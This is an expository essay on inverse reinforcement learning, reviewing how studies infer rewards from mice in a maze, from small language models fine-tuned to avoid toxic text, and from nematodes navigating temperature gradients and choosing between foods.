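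An infrared camera under the floor filmed twenty mice, one at a time, for seven hours each in the dark. Ten had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at the port. The other ten had food and water in their home cage and got nothing from the port. The mice had no training and could move freely between the cage and the maze. One mouse barely entered the maze, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

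All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their first runs from the entrance to the port could take hundreds of steps, but they made far fewer wrong turns after about ten drinks. Late in the night, about 75% of runs took the shortest route, which is six steps long. Thirsty mice are convenient subjects for IRL because they learn to choose well and researchers know the location of one strong incentive.

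But something besides water clearly drew the mice too. The thirsty mice kept exploring long after they had perfected the route to the water port. Mice that got no water in the maze spent 44% of their time there, compared with 47% for the thirsty mice.

### Reward maps that change over time

A single fixed reward suits such an animal badly, because a mouse that has just drunk usually heads somewhere else. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward change during a trip into the maze. In their method, DIRL, the reward of node s at time t is

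r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s),

where each u_k is a "goal map" that gives every node a number, and α_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. Suppose one map has a 1 at the port and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 1 at the entrance and zeros elsewhere. Weights of 3 and 1 make the port the most rewarding node, while weights of 1 and 2 make it the entrance. For a trip of 20 seconds, two maps and their weights come to 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every node at every second would take 2,540.

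The algorithm starts with random maps and weights and computes the Boltzmann-rational policy for each second. It adjusts the maps to make the mice's recorded moves more probable, then adjusts the weights, and repeats. A prior favours weights that drift slowly, because thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with single decisions. The model also assumes that at each second the mouse plans as if its current reward would last for ever.

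Ashwood and colleagues first tested DIRL on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid, where it recovered the maps and weights they had set, except for constants and scalings that can't be determined from behaviour. For the real mice, they used a clustering algorithm to select trips with similar routes, including 200 by the thirsty mice. They fitted the model to 160 of these and held back 40. The fitted model had a "water" map with a large reward at the port and a "home" map with a large reward at the entrance. The port was more rewarding at first, but the entrance overtook it after about six seconds.

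The other cohort of mice, which got no water in the maze, serves as a control. From 207 trips by these mice, DIRL inferred a home map and an "explore" map, and estimated the reward at the port to be almost exactly the maze's average. So the method doesn't find a reward at that dead end merely because of the maze's shape.

In both cohorts, DIRL predicted the withheld trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward, one of which was the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. The test was fairly easy because the withheld trips came from the same selection of similar routes as the rest, and the researchers withheld individual trips rather than all the trips of particular mice.

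### Rewards that depend on where the mouse has been

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, analyzed 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the ten thirsty mice, much less tidy data than the stereotyped stretches of about 20 steps used in earlier studies. Their method, SWIRL, assumes that a mouse is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching to another mode depends on the current mode and the mouse's location. Within a mode, the reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its present one.

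The modes cannot be observed, so the algorithm has to infer them along with the rewards. It uses its current estimate of the rewards to calculate a Boltzmann-rational policy for each mode, and uses those policies to calculate the probability that the mouse was in each mode at each step. It then adjusts the rewards and the switching probabilities to make the recorded moves more likely, and repeats the cycle 50 to 100 times.

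Ke and colleagues used three modes and obtained water, home and explore maps, although they had not given the algorithm the location of the port or the entrance. The full model predicted the mice's moves on the 20% of trajectories they held back better than versions without history dependence. In the held-back trajectory they show in detail, the mouse visits the port near the end of stretches in the water mode, as expected if the mode represents looking for water.

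In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) fitted the same 238 trajectories with a small recurrent neural network that learns how much of the past matters. Their model, PRISM, scored a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move, PRISM typically gave the move a mouse made a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. A random choice among the four possible actions would give 25%. Although PRISM predicted the moves better, its three maps are much the same as SWIRL's.

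Simulations in both papers show that better prediction doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the reward. Ke and colleagues built an agent that switches between a home reward and a water reward in a 5 × 5 grid. All four versions of SWIRL predicted its behaviour better than a fixed-reward method did, but only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that pursues a goal until barriers have frustrated it often enough, and then gives up. PRISM predicted this agent best, but its average error in the values under the "goal" reward was 2.40, compared with 2.06 for an older method with a single fixed reward. Under the "abandon" reward, PRISM's error was 5.60 and the older method's was 6.74. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error on both, but their table contradicts this.

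### What the water port can verify

The earlier *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also inferred a "thirsty" policy that leads straight to the water port. This is evidence that IRL can locate an incentive from behaviour alone, but the test is easy. By the end of the night, most runs to the port took the shortest route, so counting how often the mice visited each dead end would probably have identified the port too.

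Rosenberg and colleagues controlled how much water the mouse received at the port, but not how much it valued a drop compared with looking down another corridor, so the port can't be used to check the size of the inferred reward. DIRL also cannot show whether the entrance became more attractive as a trip went on or everywhere else became less so, because adding the same constant to the reward at every location would not change the mouse's behaviour.

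The known incentive gives one reason not to take the inferred rewards literally. In SWIRL's explore mode, the inferred reward for arriving at the port from elsewhere is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mouse already at the port, the reward is 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. Ke and colleagues sensibly attribute this to the 90-second timer, since a mouse gains nothing by waiting at a port that has stopped giving water. If so, the mouse need not have any preference for leaving. The model leaves out the time since the last drink, so it represents the timer's effect as a reward.

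This would matter if someone used the inferred reward in a different maze, such as one where the port gave a drop of water at every poke. A thirsty mouse would presumably stay and drink, while a planner with SWIRL's rewards and switching rule would tend to drink once and wander off. DIRL's changing weights have a similar problem. A mouse with constant desires for water and for whatever is in its cage might also visit the port first and then go home, because the port gives water only once every 90 seconds.

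The experimenters set no reward at the maze entrance, where the maps place the "home" reward. The models cover the 127 nodes of the maze but leave out the cage beyond, which contained food and bedding, so the "home" reward stands for everything behind the door. Ashwood and colleagues attribute its rise to satiation and fatigue, and the 2023 study calls the equivalent policy "tired". Tiredness fits poorly with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage, and that the rate of entry fell by a factor of four over the next minute. A simpler reason to expect a home reward to rise over time is that Rosenberg and colleagues define a trip as running from entrance to exit, so any complete trip ends with the mouse at the entrance, whatever brought it back.

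Exploration is even harder to check. The mice with free access to water must have had some reason to spend 44% of the night in the maze, and curiosity is a plausible one. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple local turning rules, with no memory of the places visited, largely explain how the mice search. An IRL algorithm will fit a reward map even to an animal that follows such rules, because a reward map is the only kind of output it can produce. DIRL's explore map doesn't clearly show curiosity either. It gives many nodes some reward, but gives an especially large one to a node near the entrance.

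The number of maps also depends on the researchers' judgement, because accuracy in predicting held-out behaviour isn't enough to determine it. Adding a fourth mode improved SWIRL's predictions slightly but mostly split exploration into two similar maps, and Ke and colleagues kept three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the task had two obvious events, drinking and going home, which left one mode for exploration. When they applied PRISM to recordings of robot arms, prediction kept improving up to six modes, the most they tried, but with five or more the segments became too brief to interpret.

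*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tries to make up for the lack of known true rewards by comparing inferred reward maps with a "perfect" map made by hand. For exploration, the handmade map has a reward of 0.3 at every location. A close match shows that an algorithm's map fits the researchers' idea of what exploring mice want, which is useful to know but is not independent evidence about the mice.

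Brain recordings provide an independent check on inferred rewards, and two studies have used them on mice that wandered an empty arena with no reward provided. Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL's rewards with dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region where dopamine is related to reward. Across five modes, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 between average inferred reward and average dopamine in the same kind of data, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The inferred rewards are related to dopamine, but far too weakly to settle whether any particular reward is right.

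### Language models trained to avoid toxic text

Experimenters can know much more about the incentive they give a language model than about the one they give a mouse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a language model to produce text that scores highly under a reward model, which they usually train on people's comparisons of answers. Anyone who keeps the reward model can compute its score for any text.

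Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover such a reward from two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both are tiny by current standards. The researchers trained a classifier to score comments for toxicity, made the reward the negative of that score, and used reinforcement learning to fine-tune each model on it. They then looked for a reward of the form

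R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b,

where o is a piece of text and h(o) is the list of numbers with which the original language model represents it internally. Only w and b had to be learned. The algorithm compares non-toxic outputs of the fine-tuned model with toxic outputs of the original model, and looks for weights that score the first group higher by a clear margin, much as Abbeel and Ng's method separates an expert from its rivals. Scoring a toxic output higher costs more than a correct ranking by the same amount earns.

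On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified 84.15% correctly and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 88.52% correctly. These figures measure agreement with the toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. Both inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did. A perfect reconstruction of the training reward would have made the same mistakes as the original, and so would have scored slightly lower than both.

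A simpler experiment allows a more direct comparison between the inferred and known rewards. The 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]", and the known reward was positive for a non-toxic adjective and negative for a toxic one. The inferred reward correctly identified 90% of the non-toxic examples, and 75% of the examples it classed as non-toxic were non-toxic. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.40. Part of the shortfall may come from the coarseness of the known reward, since ties in one ranking can keep tau below 1 even when the inference is perfect.

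The more serious problem is that the experimenters sorted the outputs into toxic and non-toxic before the inference began, which makes the procedure close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier on labelled examples. It would have been unlikely to find an incentive that nobody suspected, such as a bonus for flattery. Fine-tuning hardly changed how often the larger model produced toxic text, yet the reward inferred for it was more accurate than the one inferred for the smaller model, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the labels.

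Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to fine-tune the models again. The table gives the probability of a toxic output on a public set of prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the known reward | Trained on a good inferred reward | Trained on a poor inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% | 16.51% |
| 410 million | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% | 23.60% |

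The good inferred rewards did about as well as the known one, and the differences between them are within the variation across 15 repeated runs. For the smaller model, the method therefore clearly passes the third test introduced at the beginning, which is whether optimising the inferred reward produces the wanted outcome.

The poor inferred rewards came from models whose fine-tuning had failed and that still produced both toxic and non-toxic text. For the 70-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on that reward made the model more toxic than it had been before any reinforcement learning.

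Even the successful inferences produced different rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Among those that classified text well, some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave harmless text large bonuses. A single known reward was behind the behaviour, and the inferred rewards differed because the algorithm had run for different lengths of time. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the variety is a strength because it may reflect the variety of human preferences.

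### The reward used in training and the goal the model acquires

Even if an inference recovered the training reward exactly, the language model might not pursue that reward. The simulated agents in the previous section read their rewards from a table and plan with them, so the reward is part of the agent. In RLHF, the reward model is part of the training process. It scores outputs, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After training, the language model runs without the reward model. Any goals the language model has must be in its parameters, which training selected only for the text they produced.

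A language model trained to avoid toxic text might learn to avoid a list of offensive words, anything that would hurt a reader, or anything the toxicity classifier would mark down. If all three lead to the same behavior on every training prompt, they earn the same reward, and looking up the reward won't show which one the model learned. They lead to different behavior when a user asks for help reporting a threat and has to quote it, or when an insult contains no offensive word.

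Training can also stop short. Like most developers, Joselowitz and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and training runs to its optimum, the fine-tuned model produces each output o with probability

π(o) ∝ π₀(o) exp(R(o)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and R is the reward. Say the original model completes a sentence with "pleasant" or "horrible" equally often, β is 0.5 and the reward for "pleasant" is 1.10 higher. At the optimum, the model chooses "pleasant" 90% of the time, and an observer who knows β and the original model can work backwards to the right gap, 0.5 × ln 9 = 1.10. If training ends when the model chooses "pleasant" 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.42. As an estimate of the training reward this is wrong, but it may be a fair description of the preference the model has acquired so far.

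When an inferred reward disagrees with the training reward, either the inference or the training has failed. Joselowitz and colleagues take the 50% accuracy in their failed case as a sign that IRL can detect faulty RLHF. They could attribute the result to the training because they already knew that the fine-tuning had gone badly. An auditor who got 50% on somebody else's model would not know whether the training or the inference had failed.

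The mice show a similar gap. The experimenters offered water, but many of the thirsty mice's fast runs to the port fell within the 90-second pause and brought them no water. Perhaps the mice couldn't judge the time, or checking the port had become worthwhile in itself. The record of water delivered isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Changing the situation can sometimes help distinguish between explanations of a behavior. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the mice were finding the port by following a scent trail they had left on the maze. After four mice had learned the route, the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees so that any trail would lead to the wrong dead end. On their next entry, three mice went to the real port without visiting the wrong dead end, and the fourth visited it once before correcting itself.

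Joselowitz and colleagues also made changes of this kind. When they added toxic words to harmless sentences, the good inferred rewards fell, and when they removed toxic words from toxic sentences, those rewards rose, as they should. But this tested the inferred reward, not the fine-tuned model. To find out what the model had acquired, they would have had to give it prompts on which a word list, the classifier and a human reader disagree.

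## Nematodes on a temperature gradient

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. A worm raised at 20°C with plenty of food usually crawls towards 20°C when placed on a plate that is cold at one end and warm at the other. Biologists have known this since the 1970s. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied IRL to this behaviour to find out how the worms get there. Unlike the mice's maze, their plates had nothing to eat or drink. The experimenters controlled the worms' earlier experience, but they set no reward on the plate to compare with the inferred one.

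### Tracking the worms

Yamaguchi and colleagues raised all their worms at 20°C. Some had food there, and others went without it before the test. In each assay, the researchers put 80 to 150 worms in the middle of a 14 cm agar plate and tracked them for 60 minutes. The temperature rose by about 0.45°C per centimetre, from 14 to 20°C on the first plate, 17 to 23°C on the second and 20 to 26°C on the third. Worms attracted to 20°C should move toward the warm end of the first plate, stay near the middle of the second and move toward the cool end of the third. The fed worms did this. Using three plates rules out a simple preference for the middle of a plate or its warm end.

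Each worm's position gave its temperature, T, and successive positions gave the rate at which that temperature was changing, dT. A worm crawling straight up the gradient warms by roughly 0.01°C per second. The model's state consists of T and dT. The researchers left out position because a worm has no way of knowing where it is on the plate. They included dT because earlier recordings had shown that a pair of temperature-sensing neurons, AFD, respond to changes in temperature.

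### Drift and control

The model assumes that a worm tends to keep doing what it is already doing. If it makes no effort to steer, its next temperature is its current one plus the change expected at the current rate, and the rate itself stays the same, with some random noise in both. The worm can depart from this passive drift, but doing so has a cost. Its net reward at each step is

r(s) − KL[π(·|s) ‖ p(·|s)],

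where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, p(s′|s) is the probability that drift alone takes the worm from s to s′, and π(s′|s) is the probability when the worm steers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero for a worm that merely drifts. The policy with the highest total net reward is

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)) / Σ_y p(y|s) exp(v(y)),

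where v is the value function.

Suppose a worm at 18°C is equally likely to drift into a slightly warmer or a slightly cooler state, and the warmer state's value is 1.10 higher. Since exp(1.10) is about 3, the worm enters the warmer state three times as often as the cooler one, or 75% of the time. Steering this way reduces its reward by 0.13 units per step. An observer who knows the drift and sees the 75% can calculate the 1.10 difference in value. The calculation is the same as for the fine-tuned language model in the previous section, with drift in place of the original model.

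To infer v from the tracks, Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the possible combinations of T and dT into a grid and looked for the value of each cell that made the recorded movements most probable. Worms visit some cells rarely, so an unrestricted fit would follow the noise. The researchers therefore maximised

log L(v) − λ Σ_s Σ_s′ |v(s) − v(s′)|²,

where L(v) is the probability of the recorded movements given v, and s′ runs over the neighbours of each cell s. The second term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring cells, on the reasoning that an animal acts similarly in similar states. The reward then follows from the value function:

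r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)).

With unlimited data, this procedure would identify a single reward function, which no method could do for the two-state program without extra assumptions. This result also depends on assumptions. The model fixes the size of the control cost, leaves out discounting, lets the reward depend only on the state and treats the drift as known. The last assumption is the hardest to justify, because measuring drift directly would require observing a worm that has no purposes. Yamaguchi and colleagues set the amount of noise in the drift to whatever best predicted the tracks of ordinary worms, which already include any steering. If drift actually took the worm to the warmer state 60% of the time, the same 75% would imply a gap in value of only 0.69.

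### What the value maps showed

Yamaguchi and colleagues present their results as maps of exp(v), which they call desirability. The map for fed worms peaks at 20°C with no change in temperature, and it has two bands. In the diagonal band, warming is desirable below 20°C and cooling is desirable above it. The researchers call this directed migration. In the other band, a constant temperature is desirable, whatever that temperature is. They call this isothermal migration, and it fits the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature.

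The researchers repeated the analysis on starved worms and on three genetically altered strains, which lacked the AFD, AWC and ASI neurons respectively. AFD and AWC sense temperature, while ASI senses chemicals.

| Worms | Where they went | What the map favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | To 20°C | 20°C, with both bands |
| Without ASI | To 20°C | Much the same as for fed worms |
| Without AWC | To 20°C | Much the same as for fed worms |
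| Without AFD | To the cold end | Lower temperatures, whatever the rate of change |
| Starved | Spread over the colder part, avoiding the warmer part | Temperatures away from 20°C, and constant temperature |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that fed worms steer by both temperature and its rate of change, as a driver nearing a stop line uses both distance and speed. They think starved worms escape from 20°C using temperature alone. This can be true only of the escape, because the starved worms' map still contains the isothermal band, which reflects a preference for constant temperature and so depends on the rate of change.

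### How well the checks support the maps

The researchers first tested the method on simulated movements, which they generated from a value function they had chosen. They gave the method some of this data. On the rest, the smoothness penalty reduced the error in the inferred strategy by 88.1%. The true value function was known exactly because the researchers had chosen it. But the simulated worms followed the method's assumptions about drift and control, and real worms may not.

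The second check was cross-validation. The researchers split the recordings into nine parts and repeatedly fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth. The model with both T and dT predicted movements better than one with T alone (p = 0.0002), so they infer that fed worms use both kinds of information. This check can be run without knowing what worms value, but it can't show whether the inferred values are correct. It may not even show what information the worms use. A worm that is warming now will probably be warmer a moment later simply because it is still moving, so its rate of temperature change should help an observer predict its next temperature even if the worm doesn't use that information.

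They also used the fitted model to simulate worms starting at 15, 20 and 25°C. Most ended up around 20°C. The real worms used to fit the model had gathered there too, so the simulation shows that the model retained the main feature of its data, but it is not new evidence about the worms' reward.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the two bands could be due to chance by making 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records, which fluctuated about as smoothly as the originals but contained no strategy. None produced bands as strong as the real ones (p < 0.001 for each band), so the pattern is very unlikely to be chance. However, any mechanism that guides worms to 20°C would probably pass the same test, whether or not it involves a reward.

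The worms without ASI neurons were a final check. They navigated normally, and their map again showed both bands. This is a useful replication in a second strain, but it only adds more behaviour interpreted with the same model.

The worm's neurons provide better evidence, independent of the tracks. Physiologists had already found that AFD responds to changes in temperature, and when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed AFD, the map no longer depended on the rate of change. This agreement supports the claim that fed worms use the rate of change, but it is weaker evidence of what they value. A worm without AFD may have come to prefer the cold, as its map implies, or it may have lost the means of finding 20°C. The method can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that the worm steers as well as its control costs allow.

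For fed worms, we can also compare the map with an attraction biologists already knew about. *A novel and conserved protein AHO-3 is required for thermotactic plasticity* reports that worms raised with food at 17, 20 or 23°C each migrated to the temperature they had come from, so an experimenter can choose a worm's destination by choosing the temperature it is raised at. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised all their worms at 20°C, and IRL correctly put the peak there. This check is about as easy as finding the water port in the mouse maze, since counting where the worms gathered would also have given 20°C. A harder check, which they did not run, would be to raise worms at 17°C and see whether the peak moves.

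The behaviour of starved worms was less settled. *The Intersection of Aging, Longevity Pathways, and Learning and Memory*, a review, describes some studies in which worms avoided the temperature at which they had starved and another in which they merely stopped preferring it. The dip at 20°C in the inferred map suggests avoidance. But *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Matsuyama and Mori, 2020) reports that starved worms on a plate centred at 17°C lost their attraction to 20°C and dispersed.

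### What the method left out

The choice of states limits what the method can discover. In a map of temperature and its rate of change, any preference will appear in those terms, even if the worm is responding to something else. The effect of hunger, for instance, is visible here only because the researchers fit a separate map to hungry worms.

The method also missed sharp turns. Worms crawl in long, gently curving runs with occasional sharp turns between them. The runs supply far more data points, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relation between their map and the rate of sharp turns. But Takeishi, Yeon and colleagues (2020), in *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity*, report that worms warmer than their cultivation temperature return to it mainly by timing these turns. They turn less often while cooling and more often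 while warming, and they tend to come out of a turn facing the cooler side. So the inferred strategy probably leaves out much of how worms above 20°C return to that temperature.

Takeishi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that starvation changes what a worm prefers. After three hours without food, their worms no longer moved down a gradient towards the temperature at which they had grown up. Some of the worms had an ion channel that let the researchers silence the AWC neurons with histamine. Silencing AWC only during the three hours of starvation made no difference, but silencing it only during the test restored the migration. The starved worms evidently still had what they needed to move towards the old temperature, and activity in AWC was blocking that movement.

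A hungry worm may still have its temperature preference but be unable to act on it. Or AWC, which also detects food odours, may make finding food a higher priority than reaching the right temperature, as Takeishi and colleagues speculate. In both cases, an IRL method that assumes the worm steers well will infer a new value function.

Even the worms' well-known attraction to their cultivation temperature depends on conditions on the plate. According to *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, worms on gradients steeper than 1.5°C per centimetre move towards the cold whatever temperature they grew up at. *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis* reports that worms placed below their cultivation temperature didn't favour either direction. A planner using the reward inferred by Yamaguchi and colleagues would presumably still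 head for 20°C on a steep gradient. An inferred reward is supposed to carry over to new environments, and a steeper gradient is a fairly small change.

### A steering rule without a reward

A worm might produce the same tracks by following a simple rule about when to curve, without optimizing a reward. *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo, 2021) investigated this with a simulated worm. (Ikeda also co-wrote the IRL study.) The worm's circuit contained AFD, three types of interneuron, two sets of neck motor neurons and a generator for the crawling rhythm. The researchers didn't know the strengths of most connections, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for values of 23 parameters that would make the simulated worm migrate and curve like real ones.

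Eight of their 200 searches produced a good match. The connection strengths in these eight circuits had little in common, but the circuits all steered the same way. The worm's path became straighter when the temperature rose as it moved forwards, and more curved when the temperature fell.

Ikeda and colleagues then removed the circuit and kept only the relation between heading, temperature and curvature. At each step this relation determined how sharply the simulated worm curved, but chance determined whether it curved towards the warmer or the cooler side, so the worm could no longer aim at anything. It still migrated towards the warmth, and its path bent on average towards higher temperatures, as the paths of real worms do. This happens because a path that leads towards the warmth stays fairly straight, while one that leads away keeps bending until it points somewhere else.

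The simulated rule is a rival explanation only for the diagonal band on the map. Part of the migration was built into the simulation, because its sharp turns followed statistics from real worms, whose turns already favour the right direction. Ikeda and colleagues left isothermal tracking for future models, and expect it to depend on a different signal, the small temperature changes the worm senses as it swings its head.

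A worm could pursue a reward by following the rule, so the two are compatible, but the reward adds to the explanation only if it predicts something the rule doesn't. Suppose a strip of cold agar lay between a worm at 17°C and the part of the plate at 20°C. An animal that valued 20°C and knew the layout would cross the strip, while an animal following the rule would tend to veer away from it. The worm in the IRL model doesn't know the layout and finds cooling undesirable below 20°C, so that model also predicts that it would veer away. Yamaguchi and colleagues compactly describe how fed worms move during their runs, but their results don't require the worm to have a reward.

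### Steering as the origin of values

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, propose looking for values in this kind of steering. Taxis is the movement of an organism along a gradient, such as a bacterium's movement towards food. They start from the familiar difficulty for IRL that behaviour depends on both an agent's values and its beliefs, so an observer who doesn't know how the agent forms its beliefs can't infer its values from behaviour alone. In their view, asking people doesn't solve the problem, because self-reports are a poor measure of preference.

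They propose starting with an animal whose beliefs hardly matter. People and mice act on predictions that they have learned. *C. elegans*, according to Sennesh and Ramstead, can associate cues from different senses but not cues at different times, so its taxis reflects only the present stimulus. They define its reward at time t as

r(t) = ∇log γ(z) · dz/dt = |∇log γ(z)| × speed × cos θ,

where z is the animal's position, γ(z) is the density of whatever attracts it there, weighted by its current needs, and θ is the angle between its heading and the steepest way up. The reward is positive when the animal approaches the attractant, zero when it moves across the gradient and negative when it retreats. Because of the logarithm, a rise in density from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a rise from 10 to 20. Some sensory neurons do appear to respond to proportional changes of this kind, which is the main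 evidence Sennesh and Ramstead offer for the formula.

Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that evolution later adapted the same machinery so that animals also steer through a space of bodily states, and that the pleasant or unpleasant quality of human feelings evolved from this signal. If so, an aligned AI system would have to represent people's feelings as well as their choices. The paper is a proposal based on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. They acknowledge that an account of humans would need many more dimensions, along with learned associations and an understanding of other minds.

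Tracks alone could not confirm their formula, even for a worm. Suppose an animal with a discount factor of 0.9 gets one unit of reward at each step for every unit by which log γ has risen. Its best policy is the same as if it got 0.1 units per step for every unit of log γ at the place it has reached, because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. As long as the animal's needs stay constant, an observer can't tell from its movements whether it is rewarded for approaching the attractant or for being near it.

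Neural recordings might tell the two apart. If a neuron carried r(t), an experimenter could compare the reward read from it with the reward inferred from the tracks. This would be an independent check, but the existing recordings don't provide one for temperature. Both Takeishi and colleagues and Matsuyama and Mori found that AFD responds to temperature in almost the same way in fed and starved worms, although their behaviour differs. Warming is also desirable for a fed worm at 17°C but undesirable for one at 23°C. AFD therefore seems to signal how the temperature is changing, and some other part of the worm must determine whether the change is good. In the hypothesis, the weights for the animal's current needs determine this. If researchers have to estimate those weights from behaviour, the check is no longer independent.

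Matsuyama and Mori propose a different neural signal, the timing between AFD and AIY, the interneuron that receives its output. In fed worms at about 16 to 18°C, the two neurons became active together, whereas in starved worms AIY tended to lag behind AFD, by around 15 seconds in one test. Matsuyama and Mori suggest that this lag encodes the worm's thermal preference. But between 18 and 21°C, the timing was the same in both groups even though their behaviour differed. They also chose this interpretation because it matched how the worms moved, so the lag isn't yet independent evidence of what the worms prefer.

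Thermotaxis also depends on learned predictions. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes it as an association between temperature and food, and reports that a worm needs two to four hours to acquire a new temperature memory. A worm that leaves 17°C for 20°C is responding to where it used to eat as well as to its current surroundings. It may value only the food it previously found at 20°C, not the temperature itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that directed migration exploits this association, but their method could only assign the reward to temperature because food was not among the states. Offering a worm a choice of food is a more direct way to find out what it prefers to eat.

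## Nematodes choosing between two foods

Economists can test whether any stable preferences could explain a set of choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to worms that divided their feeding between two kinds of bacteria. The test establishes only whether some utility function, here a scoring of combinations of foods, could account for all the choices, and doesn't infer a reward function.

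### Choices that no utility function fits

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and oranges, and (1, 3) means one apple and three oranges. One day apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and she buys (1, 3) for 7, although (3, 1) would have cost 5. The next day the prices are swapped, and she buys (3, 1) for 7, although (1, 3) would have cost 5.

If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. On the first day she could also have bought (3, 2) with her 7, which is better than (3, 1). Since she chose (1, 3) instead, it must be worth more to her than (3, 1). On the second day she could have bought (2, 3) with her 7, which is better than (1, 3). Since she chose (3, 1) instead, it must be worth more to her than (1, 3), which contradicts the first conclusion.

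The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) excludes such contradictions, including those that involve more than two purchases. A purchase reveals a preference for x over y if the shopper chose x when y cost no more. These preferences can form a chain, from x to y and from y to z. GARP requires that if a chain leads from x to y, the shopper never chose y when x was strictly cheaper:

p_y · y ≤ p_y · x,

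where p_y is the list of prices at which she chose y. Satisfying GARP is both necessary and sufficient for some increasing utility function to fit the choices. The economist Sydney Afriat also devised an index of how badly choices fail. It is 1 for consistent choices and 5/7, or about 0.71, for this shopper, because each time the bundle she passed over cost 5 of the 7 she spent.

### Prices and budgets for a worm

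A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and biologists call each contraction a pump. Katzen and colleagues treated pumps as the worm's money, so the price of a food is the number of pumps the worm needs to swallow a given quantity of it. Halving the density of the bacteria therefore doubles the price.

Their apparatus, the Y-chip, runs two streams of liquid side by side. A vacuum clamp holds a worm by its middle at the border between the streams, leaving its head free to swing from one to the other. Electrodes detect each pump, and a camera records which stream the head is in. One stream carried *Comamonas*, on which worms grow well, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly.

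Some worms pumped much more than others, so the researchers used the fraction of pumps each worm made in each stream, which sets every budget to 1. If *Comamonas* has a density of 1 and *Bacillus* a density of 2, their prices are 1 and 0.5. A worm that makes 60% of its pumps in *Comamonas* gets 0.6 units of it and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units of *Bacillus*. This uses its whole budget (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1), so it can get more of one food only by giving up some of the other.

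Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms on seven choice sets, each with a different pair of food densities. Of these worms, 104 had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and the other 99 had not. Each worm fed for 12 minutes on only one choice set, because a longer series of meals might have changed its appetite. A single choice can't violate GARP, so the researchers applied it to the averages of groups of 6 to 28 worms. Their results therefore don't show that any individual worm is consistent.

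### What the worms chose

At equal densities, both trained and untrained worms made most of their pumps in *Comamonas*, and the trained worms favoured it more strongly. The share of pumps in *Comamonas* rose with its density relative to *Bacillus*. When *Comamonas* was very dilute, even the trained worms fed mostly on *Bacillus*.

Katzen and colleagues found no violation of GARP in the averages of either group. They also simulated 100 million sets of averages with as much random variation as the real ones and found none. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to have hidden a violation.

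They then fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers,

U = (β q_C^ρ + (1 − β) q_B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where q_C and q_B are the amounts of *Comamonas* and *Bacillus*, and β is the weight on *Comamonas*. The exponent ρ describes how readily one food replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they replace each other at a fixed rate, so the worm generally does best to eat only one of them. If ρ is lower, a mixture is better. Training raised both β and ρ.

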